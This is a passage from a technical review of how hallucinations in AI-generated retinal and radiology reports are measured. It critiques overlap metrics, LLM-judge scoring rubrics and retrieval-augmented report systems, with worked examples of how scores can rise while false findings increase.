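Many retinal studies still use BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. *DREAM* (Shaik, Cherukuri and Ye, 2026) describes a retinal model designed partly to reduce hallucinations and compares it with earlier models on these metrics. Its main dataset is DeepEyeNet, whose descriptions are only 5 to 10 words long. If a draft differs from a seven-word description only in the middle word, none of its four-word sequences match and its BLEU-4 score is 0, whether that word is the wrong disease or a harmless synonym.

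When reference reports follow a template, a report with the wrong diagnosis can still score highly on word overlap. Jalili, Gavhane and colleagues (2025), in *Glaucoma Detection and Structured OCT Report Generation*, trained a model to report on OCT scans of the area around the optic nerve. Software wrote the reference reports by filling in a template with the diagnosis and the areas where the nerve fibre layer was thin. The template for a healthy eye has 17 words, so a report that matched it except for saying "Glaucoma" instead of "Healthy" would have a ROUGE-L of 0.94.

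The model's drafts scored 0.82 on BLEU and 0.99 on BERTScore, but its diagnoses were right for only 86% of scans, compared with 75% for always guessing the more common diagnosis. It was 89% to 94% accurate on thinning in the sectors nearest the nose, about what it would have scored by always answering "no thinning".

Jalili and colleagues also trained the model to refuse to report on unusable scans. It recognised only 44% of them, so it presumably wrote a normal-looking report for most of the rest. A text metric can't detect this problem if the test excludes unusable scans.

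### EyecareGPT: deducting points for each error

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *EyecareGPT*, had five experts design a scoring system for eye reports. GPT-4 compares the draft with the reference report, without seeing the image, and answers ten questions. Nine of them affect the score, which starts at 100:

| Error or flaw | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Each abnormal finding that is only in the draft | 1 |
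| Each wrong severity | 4 |
| Each wrong location | 4 |
| Each key finding that the draft leaves out | 6 |
| No diagnosis | 2 |
| Exam type missing or wrong | 2 |
| No treatment recommendation | 2 |
| Unclear structure | 5 |
| Any particularly serious clinical error | 15 |

The judge also decides whether the diagnosis is approximately right, but this doesn't affect the score.

The score drops by one point for an invented finding, six for an omission and five for an unclear layout. The small penalty for invented findings makes the total a poor measure of hallucination, though it makes some sense if the reference report is incomplete, because the extra finding may be real. The example draft would lose one point for the new vessels, six for the missing exudates and two for not naming the type of exam, leaving 91, which Li and colleagues call "excellent". If GPT-4 also classed the new vessels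 as a particularly serious error, the score would fall to 76, in the range that needs review.

A draft whose only error was the invented vessels would score 84, even after the penalty for a serious error. That score is in the "usable" range, even though Li and colleagues describe drafts in that range as having no serious clinical errors.

The paper's own results show that the scale is generous. On reports of angiography (photographs of the eye after a dye injection), EyecareGPT's smaller version averaged 85.5 points, but GPT-4 judged only 52.6% of its diagnoses to be correct. The system deducts points for leaving out a diagnosis but not for giving a wrong one, unless the judge considers the mistake particularly serious.

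Li and colleagues tested report writing on angiography, ultrasound of the front of the eye and CT, but not on retinal photographs or OCT. They also had doctors score EyecareGPT's reports with the same system, and the doctors' scores were close to GPT-4's. The comparison shows scores and deductions in four areas. Similar totals are encouraging, but GPT-4 and the doctors could deduct the same number of points overall but from different reports.

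### RetiBridge: a judge that sees the images

A judge given only text has to rely on the reference answer. In *OphIn-500K* (2026), a dataset of questions about eye images, the judge's instructions state that it can't see the image and must treat the supplied answer as the truth. In *RetiBridge*, Gao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead give their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, a retinal photograph, an OCT scan, the patient's diagnosis and 37 measurements of the retina. The judge isn't told which model wrote the report and scores it from 0 to 100 on six criteria.

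The next table shows these scores for four of the models, followed by two other measures. Macro F1 compares the diagnosis in the report with the patient's health records.

| Measure | What it covers | RetiBridge | OpenAI o3 | GPT-4o | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative accuracy | Measurements | 78.2 | 58.3 | 53.5 | 15.6 |
| Qualitative accuracy | Descriptions of findings | 46.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 35.2 |
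| Evidence grounding | Support from the images and measurements | 68.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| Reasoning consistency | Contradictions | 66.4 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Coverage | Key structures and findings | 65.6 | 62.7 | 49.5 | 45.5 |
| Error severity | Serious errors (higher is better) | 60.6 | 61.6 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| BERTScore | Similarity to the reference | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | Diagnosis | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

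The rubric separates the models much better than BERTScore does. GPT-4o and Lingshu-32B have the same BERTScore, although Lingshu's measurements are far less accurate. However, none of the rubric's six criteria counts invented findings separately. An invented lesion could lower the scores for qualitative accuracy, evidence grounding and error severity, but so could other mistakes.

The reference reports used for BERTScore are also a problem, because o3 wrote them using the images, the measurements and the diagnosis. RetiBridge then learned from o3's reports on other patients. These two models have the highest BERTScores, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect a shared style.

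The rubric avoids this by not using the reference reports, but it still favours RetiBridge because RetiBridge was trained on reports full of the measurements that the judge checks, and the other models were not. Many of these measurements come from the full three-dimensional scan, but the models were given only one slice. A model could still score fairly well by learning typical values, so it would be useful to know how a fixed report with average measurements scores.

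The low diagnosis scores are hard to interpret because the diagnoses include high blood pressure and diabetes, and many people with these conditions have no visible damage to the retina. A model that reported only what is visible in the image could therefore be marked wrong. The test also used only left eyes, so it can't show whether a model confuses left and right. Gao and colleagues leave a broader evaluation by experts to future work.

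### What ophthalmologists found when they read the drafts

In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained a model called RetinaVLM on OCT scans of people with age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a common cause of sight loss in older people. Two senior ophthalmologists, with 25 and 32 years of experience, then rated 84 reports without knowing who had written them. They looked at each scan before judging whether its report was correct, complete and concise.

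| Author | Reports | Correct | Complete | Concise | 95% interval for correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 28 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6% to 31% |
| RetinaVLM | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 46% to 79% |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 28 | 25 | 24 | 22 | 73% to 96% |

ChatGPT-4o repeatedly reported fluid under the retina that wasn't there. It also missed two important signs of late AMD in every scan that showed them. RetinaVLM made fewer mistakes, but it reported a small cyst in a healthy retina and sometimes reported fluid that wasn't there, which led it to assign too advanced a stage of disease.

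The study also shows that whether a referral counts as wrong can depend on local rules. RetinaVLM recommended urgent referral for 40 of 95 patients, and 23 of those referrals were correct by the standard the ophthalmologists had agreed on. Its instructions were to refer anyone with fluid in the retina. The junior ophthalmologists didn't refer patients whose fluid probably came from mechanical pulling on the retina, because the usual AMD drugs don't treat that. The senior ophthalmologists preferred to have such patients checked. Anyone scoring referrals therefore has to state which rule the model was supposed to follow.

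ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, so its result of 4 out of 28 doesn't show how current models perform. The newer results measure different things. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 10,076 multiple-choice questions about OCT images. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, answered 62.0% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It answered 75.8% of the questions about what is visible in the image correctly, but only 38.5% of those about severity, treatment and prognosis. The three proprietary models were all small, fast versions, so larger models might do better.

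Qin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *VOLMO*, trained a small open model for eye images. Two healthcare professionals rated its descriptions 4.43 out of 5 for conciseness and 4.41 for readability, about two points higher than those of MedGemma-27B, a much larger medical model. A concise, readable description can still be false, and the model's F1 for grading diabetic retinopathy was only 0.47. Neither study repeats Holland and colleagues' test, in which specialists checked whole reports against the scans.

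### HalluciGuard-Eye: retrieving from a knowledge graph

*HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) combines a retrieval system for retinal images with a new metric for hallucinations. The system retrieves from a knowledge graph made of triplets, each linking two medical terms by a relation, such as "diabetic retinopathy – can cause – new blood vessels". The graph has 47,832 terms and 156,294 triplets, which software extracted from clinical guidelines, disease classifications, grading scales and published papers. In a check of 3,000 triplets, the sources supported 92.7%. If that sample is representative, the graph contains about 11,000 unsupported triplets.

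The system works as follows:

1. It identifies the medical terms in a candidate report and combines their embeddings into one search query. Terms linked to sight-threatening disease get more weight.
2. It retrieves triplets in which at least one term has a cosine similarity above 0.75 to the query.
3. It follows relations from those terms for up to two steps and keeps triplets that score above 0.6.
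4. As the language model writes, a learned gate controls how much the image and the retrieved evidence influence each word.
5. The model produces five candidate reports, and the system picks the one with the highest total score.

The total for each candidate is

score = log P + 0.3 × alignment + 0.4 × grounding

P is the probability the model assigns to the report. Alignment is a learned measure of how well the report matches the image. Grounding is the average similarity between each claim in the report and the retrieved evidence closest to it.

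The search query comes from the candidate report, not the image, so a report that mentions new blood vessels will tend to retrieve evidence about new blood vessels. Almost any standard medical statement could therefore get a high grounding score.

The last step may also have a limited effect. If alignment and grounding both lie between 0 and 1, they can add at most 0.7 to the score. Since e^0.7 is about 2, a report with less than half the probability of the model's most likely report can't overtake it.

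Wu and colleagues tested the retrieval separately on 3,512 photographs from EyePACS, a public collection for grading diabetic retinopathy. Giving important terms more weight increased the share of critical evidence found in the top 20 results from 78.1% to 87.6%. It also lowered the hallucination rate, the share of responses with at least one hallucination, from 24.9% to 22.2%. Following relations for four steps instead of two increased the share of critical evidence found to 89.8%, but raised the hallucination rate to 23.6%, probably because it also brought in irrelevant material.

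### The Hierarchical Factuality Score

The new metric, the Hierarchical Factuality Score (HFS), has three parts:

HFS = 0.25 × AA + 0.40 × PC + 0.35 × CRV

- **AA (anatomical accuracy)** is the share of the anatomical structures in the report that a detection program confirms in the image.
- **PC (pathological characterization)** compares each lesion in the report with the experts' annotations. It is the sum of w × similarity divided by the sum of w, where the weight w ranges from 1 for mild lesions to 3 for sight-threatening ones.
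- **CRV (clinical recommendation validity)** is the share of recommendations that the graph connects to the patient's true diagnosis in three steps or fewer.

In the invented example, the draft names one structure, the optic disc, so AA is 1. Suppose the haemorrhages match the annotations perfectly and have a weight of 1, while the new vessels have a weight of 3 and a similarity of 0.2. PC is then (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) / (1 + 3) = 0.4. The referral is appropriate, so CRV is 1. Together, these scores give an HFS of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.35 = 0.76.

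If the draft left out the new vessels, the HFS would rise to a perfect 1.0, even though the exudates would still be missing. All three parts are averages over what the report mentions, so omissions don't lower the score. None of the three parts checks which eye the report describes.

PC may also give partial credit for a wrong lesion that is closely related to the right one, because it measures similarity between lesions with embeddings learned from the graph. Wu and colleagues also report AA for OCT scans, although they trained the detection program on retinal photographs, which look very different from OCT cross-sections.

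### A metric that shares parts with the system

| System | Hallucination rate on EyePACS | HFS | Ophthalmologists' accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.4% | 61.2 | 2.84 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 32.1% | 67.4 | 3.26 |
| Self-RAG | 29.4% | 71.2 | – |
| V-RAG | 27.8% | 73.6 | – |
| MedRAG | 25.6% | 76.2 | 3.72 |
| HalluciGuard-Eye | 22.2% | 81.7 | 4.26 |
| HalluciGuard-Eye, not trained on HFS | 25.4% | 78.2 | – |
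| HalluciGuard-Eye, no graph | 29.8% | 72.3 | – |

Wu and colleagues' headline result is that their system reduced hallucinations by 42.2% compared with LLaVA-Med, a general medical model without retrieval and the weakest of the eight models they tested against. Compared with MedRAG, the strongest, the reduction was 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.5), or 13% in relative terms.

Even that smaller difference depends on how the metric defines a hallucination. A claim counts only if its image alignment is below 0.50 and the graph also has no supporting path with a grounding score of at least 0.60. Passing either test is enough:

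| | Graph supports the claim | Graph doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Image alignment of 0.50 or more** | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Image alignment below 0.50** | Not counted | Hallucination |

A path in the graph shows that a claim makes medical sense, not that this patient's eye has the lesion. Diabetic retinopathy can cause new blood vessels, so the graph would probably support the draft's claim about them in the invented example. The metric then wouldn't count the claim as a hallucination, even if it didn't match the image. Hallucinated lesions that are typical of the patient's disease are probably also the hardest for a doctor to notice.

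HalluciGuard-Eye has an advantage on this test because it uses alignment and grounding to choose its answer. It was also trained to increase both, as well as HFS, and the other systems weren't. This is the same problem as training a chest X-ray model on GREEN and then judging it by its GREEN score. When HalluciGuard-Eye is trained without HFS, its hallucination rate is 25.4%, almost the same as MedRAG's.

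Removing the graph raises the rate to 29.8%, higher than the rate for any retrieval system in the table. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph matters. The graph does lower the measured rate, but a model that reads from the graph will write more claims that the graph supports. That alone could account for some of the improvement, even if the model reports just as many false lesions.

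The comparison systems also had no extra training on EyePACS. On Messidor-2, which HalluciGuard-Eye hadn't trained on either, its rate was 24.6% and MedRAG's was 28.2%, so training on the same collection doesn't explain the whole lead.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the graph

Five ophthalmologists rated 200 responses from each of four systems. HalluciGuard-Eye scored higher than MedRAG for accuracy (4.26 against 3.72), completeness (4.14 against 3.84) and trustworthiness (3.92 against 3.28). These ratings are better evidence than the hallucination rate that HalluciGuard-Eye writes more accurate reports. They also rank the four systems in the same order as that metric, but four averages can't show whether the metric identifies which reports contain errors.

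Wu and colleagues also compared 1,500 reports with experts' annotations. HalluciGuard-Eye got the location of lesions right 89.2% of the time and MedRAG 81.0%. For severity, the figures were 86.7% and 78.2%. Wu and colleagues don't say whether any of the annotated images had been in the training data.

In a separate group of 512 patients, 8.5% of HalluciGuard-Eye's responses contained a serious hallucination, compared with 14.4% of MedRAG's. Serious hallucinations include missed or invented sight-threatening disease and wrong referrals, so these rates include omissions that HFS does not count. Such errors could delay a referral or lead to unnecessary urgent care.

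### No retinal benchmark for the metrics

Most benchmarks with specialist error counts cover chest X-rays, as Corbière and colleagues note. There appears to be no public equivalent for retinal photographs or OCT, so nobody can calculate a Kendall's tau for HFS or the EyecareGPT score that is comparable to the figures for GREEN or RadMatch. A retinal benchmark would be useful because several chest X-ray metrics that did well on ReXVal fell to about zero on model-written reports.

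Wu and colleagues may already have some of the data needed to test whether the metric detects the same invented findings as specialists. Their five ophthalmologists also judged whether each response contained unsupported claims, and agreed with each other fairly well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.72). The paper doesn't give these judgments for each system, but publishing them next to the automatic scores would allow the comparison.

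## Comparing reports written with and without retrieval

To measure the effect of retrieval, an evaluator has the same model write reports on the same cases twice, once with retrieved text and once without, and scores both sets. Everything else has to stay the same, including the instructions and the decoding (the rule for choosing each next word). Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether retrieval caused the difference in scores.

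### Changing only the retrieved text

Soda, Salmè and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG*, compared reports written with and without retrieval. They gave LLaVA-Med, a general medical model, chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and a short instruction to describe the findings. They then repeated the test, adding the reports on the three most similar X-rays in the training data to the instruction. The model always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling did not affect either set of reports.

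They also ran both tests after fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on X-rays and reports from the same collection. The four CheXbert F1 scores (micro, 14 labels) were:

| | No retrieval | Three retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.255 | 0.498 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.470 | 0.477 |

Retrieval nearly doubled the first model's score but added only 0.007 to the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model had probably already learned most of what the retrieved reports could supply, because its training reports came from the same collection.

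Almost all of the 0.222 gain from 0.255 to 0.477 came from fine-tuning, but readers might have credited it to retrieval if the paper had reported only those two numbers. A paper that introduces retrieval and new training together therefore needs an ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time. Ideally it reports all four combinations, as in this table.

Retrieval helped more on IU-Xray, where the training set was small and the retrieved reports came from MIMIC-CXR. It raised the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.326 to 0.468. For the five most common findings, F1 without retrieval was only 0.115. Without retrieval, the model probably wrote mostly normal reports, with much of its overall F1 coming from "no finding", one of the 14 labels.

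The decoding method can affect a report's score nearly as much as retrieval does. In *HeteroRAG*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on one medical model, Lingshu-7B, and scored the reports with RaTEScore, which compares the medical terms in two reports. On IU-Xray, the model scored 58.0 out of 100 by default and 65.9 with their full retrieval system. Without retrieval, it scored 65.3 when they switched to beam search, which develops several versions of the text at once and keeps the most likely. On MIMIC-CXR, beam search lowered the score from 53.3 to 50.0, so its effect is hard to predict.

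### Training the search to find the same facts

Most systems search for X-rays that look alike, but similar images can come with very different reports. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, trained the search itself. Their system, FactMM-RAG, works as follows:

1. RadGraph converts each training report into a list of medical terms and relations.
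2. For each report, the researchers find others with the same diagnosis and a high similarity, 2 × shared items / (items in the first report + items in the second).
3. They train an embedding model to place each X-ray close to the reports that match its own report in this way.
4. For a new X-ray, the system retrieves the closest report, and a fine-tuned LLaVA model writes the draft from the image and that report.

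On 1,624 MIMIC-CXR test cases, the five-label CheXbert F1 was 0.496 for LLaVA fine-tuned without retrieval and 0.602 for FactMM-RAG. RadGraph F1 rose less, from 0.234 to 0.257. Six other search models gave CheXbert scores between 0.476 and 0.537, so retrieval with a poor search model can score slightly lower than no retrieval. The highest of these scores came from the same type of embedding model without training on matched reports, which suggests that this training accounts for about 0.065 of the gain.

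Sun and colleagues also scored the retrieved reports as if they were drafts. These reports got a CheXbert F1 of 0.605, slightly higher than the 0.602 for the drafts LLaVA wrote from them. The writing step did not improve the disease-label score, although it raised RadGraph F1 from 0.249 to 0.257. A report copied in full from another patient can thus score well above a draft written from the patient's own X-ray alone.

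Part of the gain may also come from the choice of metrics, because the researchers trained the search to match the same diagnoses and RadGraph terms they later used to score the drafts.

### Retrieval combined with preference training

A model can misuse even a well-chosen report. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *MMED-RAG* with preference training, which shows the model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour the better one. In some pairs, the worse response is a correct answer that the model gave after seeing an unrelated, noisy image. The model must have relied on the retrieved text for that answer, so the training discourages such responses. Other pairs teach the model to use helpful retrieved text and ignore misleading text.

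The system also drops weak matches. It ranks the retrieved reports by similarity and cuts the list where similarity falls sharply from one report to the next.

Xia and colleagues added these components one at a time. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are averages of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which all measure word overlap. Harvard-FairVLMed is a retinal collection.

| Version | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed |
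|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, no retrieval | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| + retrieved reports | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| + dropping weak matches | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| + preference training | 29.8 | 20.4 |

Retrieval and the selection of matches account for about 40% of the total gain on chest X-rays and 54% on retinal images. The rest came with preference training. But every version with preference training also used retrieval, so some of that gain might have appeared without any retrieved text, for example because the model learned the style of the reference reports.

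Xia and colleagues measured copying too, but only with yes-or-no questions about retinal images. They replaced the image with an unrelated, noisy one and took the questions the model then got wrong. When they added reports retrieved for the original image, the model answered 55% of these questions correctly, evidently without using the image. The full system reduced this to 28%. Retrieval also turned 43% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, and the full system reduced this to 8%. The results are encouraging, but the study has no equivalent figures for reports, which contain many statements that no one has asked about.

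HeteroRAG uses similar training but retrieves documents as well as reports. Its collection has about 1.1 million radiology images and 112,000 eye images with reports, plus research articles, textbooks, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and a knowledge graph. One model finds reports by comparing embeddings, and another writes a separate search query for each kind of document. Chen and colleagues removed images that also appeared in the test sets.

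On the retinal collection, BLEU rose from 4.2 to 10.7. The ablation that removes either the reports or the documents covers only question answering, so it doesn't measure what the documents contribute to a written report. Results for other systems in the same test suggest that the documents may contribute little. On retinal images, MIRA, which also retrieves both reports and documents, scored 9.6, and FactMM-RAG scored 9.4 with reports alone.

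Chen and colleagues' tests also show that scores carry over poorly from one paper to another. Xia and colleagues reported a retinal BLEU of 24.8 for their own system and 20.8 for FactMM-RAG. When Chen and colleagues used a different generator and the same search model for both methods, FactMM-RAG scored higher, with 9.4 against 8.2 for Xia and colleagues' system.

### Retrieving smaller pieces of text

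A whole retrieved report includes all of the other patient's findings, even those that don't apply to the new patient. *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) retrieves short phrases instead, such as "mild cardiomegaly" or "no pneumothorax". A language model extracts the phrases from the training reports and leaves out comparisons with earlier exams. For a new X-ray, a trained search model predicts which findings are present and, for each finding, picks the closest of about 243,000 stored phrases. GPT-4o then turns the phrases into a report without seeing the image.

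This design has no version without retrieval, because GPT-4o would have nothing to write about. Park and colleagues instead compared it with a version that retrieves whole sentences and doesn't remove comparisons:

| | Sentences | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing "unchanged" | 73.5% | 0.03% |
| Reports containing "prior" | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| CheXbert precision | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| CheXbert recall | 0.557 | 0.599 |
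| RadGraph precision, terms | 0.311 | 0.334 |

The phrases almost eliminated invented comparisons, although this was due more to cleaning the text than to retrieval. They had much less effect on invented diseases. CheXbert precision didn't improve, and RadGraph precision improved only slightly.

Most of the errors come from the search. Park and colleagues found that precision, pooled over all labels, was 0.517 for the retrieved phrases and 0.519 for the finished reports, after GPT-4o had rewritten them. About 48% of the positive labels in the reports therefore had no support in the reference. Some of these may be real findings that the radiologist left out, but no radiologist checked the drafts.

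Soda and colleagues kept the retrieved reports whole but tried to direct the model to the relevant parts. Their system breaks the X-ray's embedding down into a weighted sum of embeddings for common two-word phrases, such as "endotracheal tube" (a breathing tube). The five phrases with the largest weights go into the prompt as keywords, with an instruction to favour retrieved sentences that contain them. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR, this raised F1 from 0.477 to 0.488. Part of the gain may be due to another new instruction in the prompt, to rely in detail on the retrieved reports.

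Two of their examples show that retrieval can cause both unsupported findings and omissions. One patient had a catheter in the right jugular vein. The draft written with retrieval put it on the left and added congested lung vessels that the reference didn't mention. With keywords, the draft put the catheter on the correct side but still reported the congestion. In the other example, the reference described opacities (white areas) at the base of both lungs. The fine-tuned model mentioned one of them when it had only the image, but with retrieved reports it called the lungs clear.

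### Retrieval by region, and findings borrowed from similar patients

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AR-RRG*, tie the search to parts of the image. A detector draws boxes around possible abnormalities, and the system retrieves three descriptions of similar-looking areas for each box. It also retrieves one full report as a template. Their ablation on MIMIC-CXR adds one component per row until the last, which adds two:

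| Version | CheXbert F1 (micro, 14 labels) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's findings only | 0.543 | 0.036 |
| + template report | 0.548 | 0.040 |
| + phrases for each box | 0.526 | 0.078 |
| + diseases common in similar patients | 0.582 | 0.074 |
| + direct image input and fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.152 |

The phrases nearly doubled BLEU-4 but lowered the disease score, so the drafts were worded more like radiologists' reports but agreed with them less about disease. In the last row, the effect of the image input can't be separated from that of fine-tuning. The researchers also didn't test a version that had both but no retrieval.

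The fourth row comes from a step meant to catch diseases the detector missed. The system finds the ten most similar X-rays and adds any disease that at least seven of their reports mention. A disease added this way is a guess based on other patients, since the detector did not find it in the new image.

Over the whole test set, this step added a net 1,087 correct labels and 625 false ones. It worked fairly well for pleural effusion, adding 422 correct labels and 186 false ones, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it added 11 correct labels and 33 false ones. The drafts contained more unsupported findings than before, but their F1 score rose from 0.526 to 0.582.

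This can happen easily because of how F1 works. Let T be the number of correct positive labels, D the number of positive labels in all the drafts and R the number in all the references. The micro F1 is then 2T / (D + R). If a change adds n labels and c of them are correct, the score rises when

2(T + c) / (D + n + R) > 2T / (D + R)

which simplifies to

c / n > F1 / 2

When F1 is 0.526, adding labels raises it as long as more than 26% of them are correct. For Soda and colleagues' model without fine-tuning, which started at 0.255, 13% would be enough. A weak model can therefore improve its F1 by copying diseases from similar patients' reports, even if most of those diseases are wrong.

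### Closer wording in CT impressions

Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, studied a narrower task. Their models wrote only the impression, using a radiologist's written findings without access to the scan itself. The scans were CTs of the lung arteries, the usual test for a pulmonary embolism. The retrieval bank held 11,399 reports, and the test set held another 599.

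GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote impressions with no examples, with a fixed set of random examples, and with the 3, 5 or 10 most similar reports from the bank. The random examples are a useful control because a model can pick up the hospital radiologists' phrasing from any set of their reports. Similar reports gave better scores than random ones in every configuration, so the choice of examples also mattered.

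The scores were ROUGE-1, which measures shared single words, and similar measures of wording. Between reports written without examples and those written with retrieval, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.35–0.37 to 0.44–0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.25–0.37 to 0.37–0.50 for Llama. Ten examples worked best.

These scores can't show whether the closer wording came with fewer errors, because a draft that drops a "no" can still score highly. Retrieval could also raise the average by leading the model to write "pulmonary embolism" instead of "PE", without correcting any diagnoses. Sorin and colleagues claim only that the wording is closer, and say that radiologists still need to check the impressions.

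### The results side by side

The table shows results for retrieval alone where studies report them. The row for Idoko and colleagues covers their test with similar patients' reports.

| Study | What is retrieved | Generator | Dataset | Metric | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Unsupported findings counted separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One report | LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, 5 labels | 0.496 | 0.602 | No |
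| Xia and colleagues | Reports | LLaVA-Med | IU-Xray | Average word overlap | 10.0 | 13.2 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Reports and documents | Lingshu-7B | MIMIC-CXR | RaTEScore | 53.3 | 60.7, including new training | No |
| Park and colleagues | Key phrases | GPT-4o | MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert precision | Not possible (0.492 with sentences) | 0.491 | Partly, through precision |
| Soda and colleagues | Three reports | LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.255 | 0.498 | No |
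| Soda and colleagues | Three reports | LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.470 | 0.477 | No |
| Soda and colleagues | Three reports | LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | IU-Xray | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.326 | 0.468 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Template and phrases | Mistral-7B | MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.543 | 0.526 | For one step |
| Sorin and colleagues | 3 to 10 reports | GPT-4o | CT impressions | ROUGE-1 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.44–0.47 | No |
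| Sorin and colleagues | 3 to 10 reports | Llama 3.1 70B | CT impressions | ROUGE-1 | 0.25–0.37 | 0.37–0.50 | No |
| Idoko and colleagues | Three reports | LLaVA-1.5 | 100 MIMIC-CXR studies | CheXbert F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | Yes |
| **Retinal images** | | | | | | | |
| Xia and colleagues | Reports | LLaVA-Med | Harvard-FairVLMed | Average word overlap | 13.4 | 15.9 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Reports and documents | Lingshu-7B | Harvard-FairVLMed | BLEU | 4.2 | 10.7, including new training | No |

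Retrieval usually makes drafts more similar to the reference report, in wording or in disease labels. The gain is largest for models with no training on the task and can almost disappear after fine-tuning on the collection being searched. But FactMM-RAG, which used a search trained for the purpose, improved a fine-tuned model by 0.106.

### Which studies measured hallucination

Six of the eight studies, all but those by Sorin and Idoko, present their scores as evidence of more accurate reports or fewer hallucinations. Xia and colleagues, for example, describe a 69.1% improvement in report generation as a gain in factual accuracy, but the scores behind that figure measure only word overlap. Zhang and colleagues write that their retrieval eliminates hallucinations, but adding phrases lowered their label score, and the step that borrows diseases from similar patients added 625 false labels.

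Only Idoko and colleagues counted unsupported findings in reports written with and without retrieval. With retrieval, CheXbert F1 doubled, but the rate of retrieval-induced hallucination rose from 0.00 to 0.76, and 95% of the reports copied at least eight consecutive words from the retrieved text that weren't in the reference. The rate without retrieval has to be zero, because a model can't copy findings from reports it never received. The result therefore shows that other patients' findings often end up in the drafts, but not whether retrieval increased the total number of unsupported findings, since it could also have prevented some that the model would otherwise have invented.

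Retrieval can correct hallucinations in individual cases. *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (2026) describes a draft report on a chest CT that listed arteries in the legs, which the scan didn't cover. After retrieval, the model replaced that sentence with one about calcium in the aorta, which matched the reference.

There is less evidence for retinal reports. Neither of the retinal rows includes a disease score or a count of invented lesions. HalluciGuard-Eye reports a hallucination rate with and without its knowledge graph, but its metric doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if the graph supports it.

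A more informative comparison would count the unsupported findings that retrieval removes from each draft and those it adds. *MARCH* (2026), a CT system, would suit this comparison because it writes a first draft, then retrieves three similar cases and revises the text. For chest X-rays, researchers who report CheXbert F1 could already publish part of this information, because they count false labels to calculate the score.

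## Testing what a system does with misleading retrieved reports

Even a good search sometimes returns reports on patients with different diseases. An average score shows little about how the model responds to them, because gains from helpful reports can hide the damage from misleading ones. A stress test therefore gives the model misleading reports on purpose.

Idoko and colleagues ran such a test on 100 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, using the system described in the first section. The model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote three drafts for each study, one from the image alone, one with the reports on the three most similar X-rays, and one with reports chosen because they listed none of the patient's diseases. CheXbert extracted the findings from all the texts.

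| | Image only | Ordinary retrieval | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Drafts with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Drafts with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Omission rate | 80% | 74% | 78% |

Mismatched reports reduced F1 to about a fifth of what the model achieved from the image alone. Ordinary retrieval doubled F1 but also raised the share of drafts with an unsupported finding from 32% to 80%.

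### How accuracy and hallucination can rise together

F1 is calculated from individual labels, whereas the hallucination rate counts drafts with at least one false label. In the running example, the reference report has two positive labels, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. Suppose the model sees only the image and reports no disease. Its F1 is 0, and it has no unsupported findings. With retrieval, it reports an effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumonia. Its F1 rises to 0.8, but the draft now counts toward the hallucination rate because pneumonia is not in the reference report.

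The same thing happened across the test set. LLaVA-1.5 missed most of the findings when it used the image alone, so mentioning more diseases could raise its score a lot. Under the rule from the previous section, adding labels to drafts with an F1 of 0.201 raises the score if more than about 10% of the new labels are correct. On average, 27% of the labels in the retrieved reports were correct for the new patient, and those reports covered 60% of the diseases that abnormal patients had. A program that copied every retrieved label without using the X-ray would therefore have an F1 of roughly 0.38, close to the 0.402 the model achieved.

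In 55 of the 100 studies, retrieval restored a correct finding that the image-only draft had left out. The omission rate still fell only slightly, perhaps because a draft with even one missing finding counts towards it.

### Separating copied findings from coincidences

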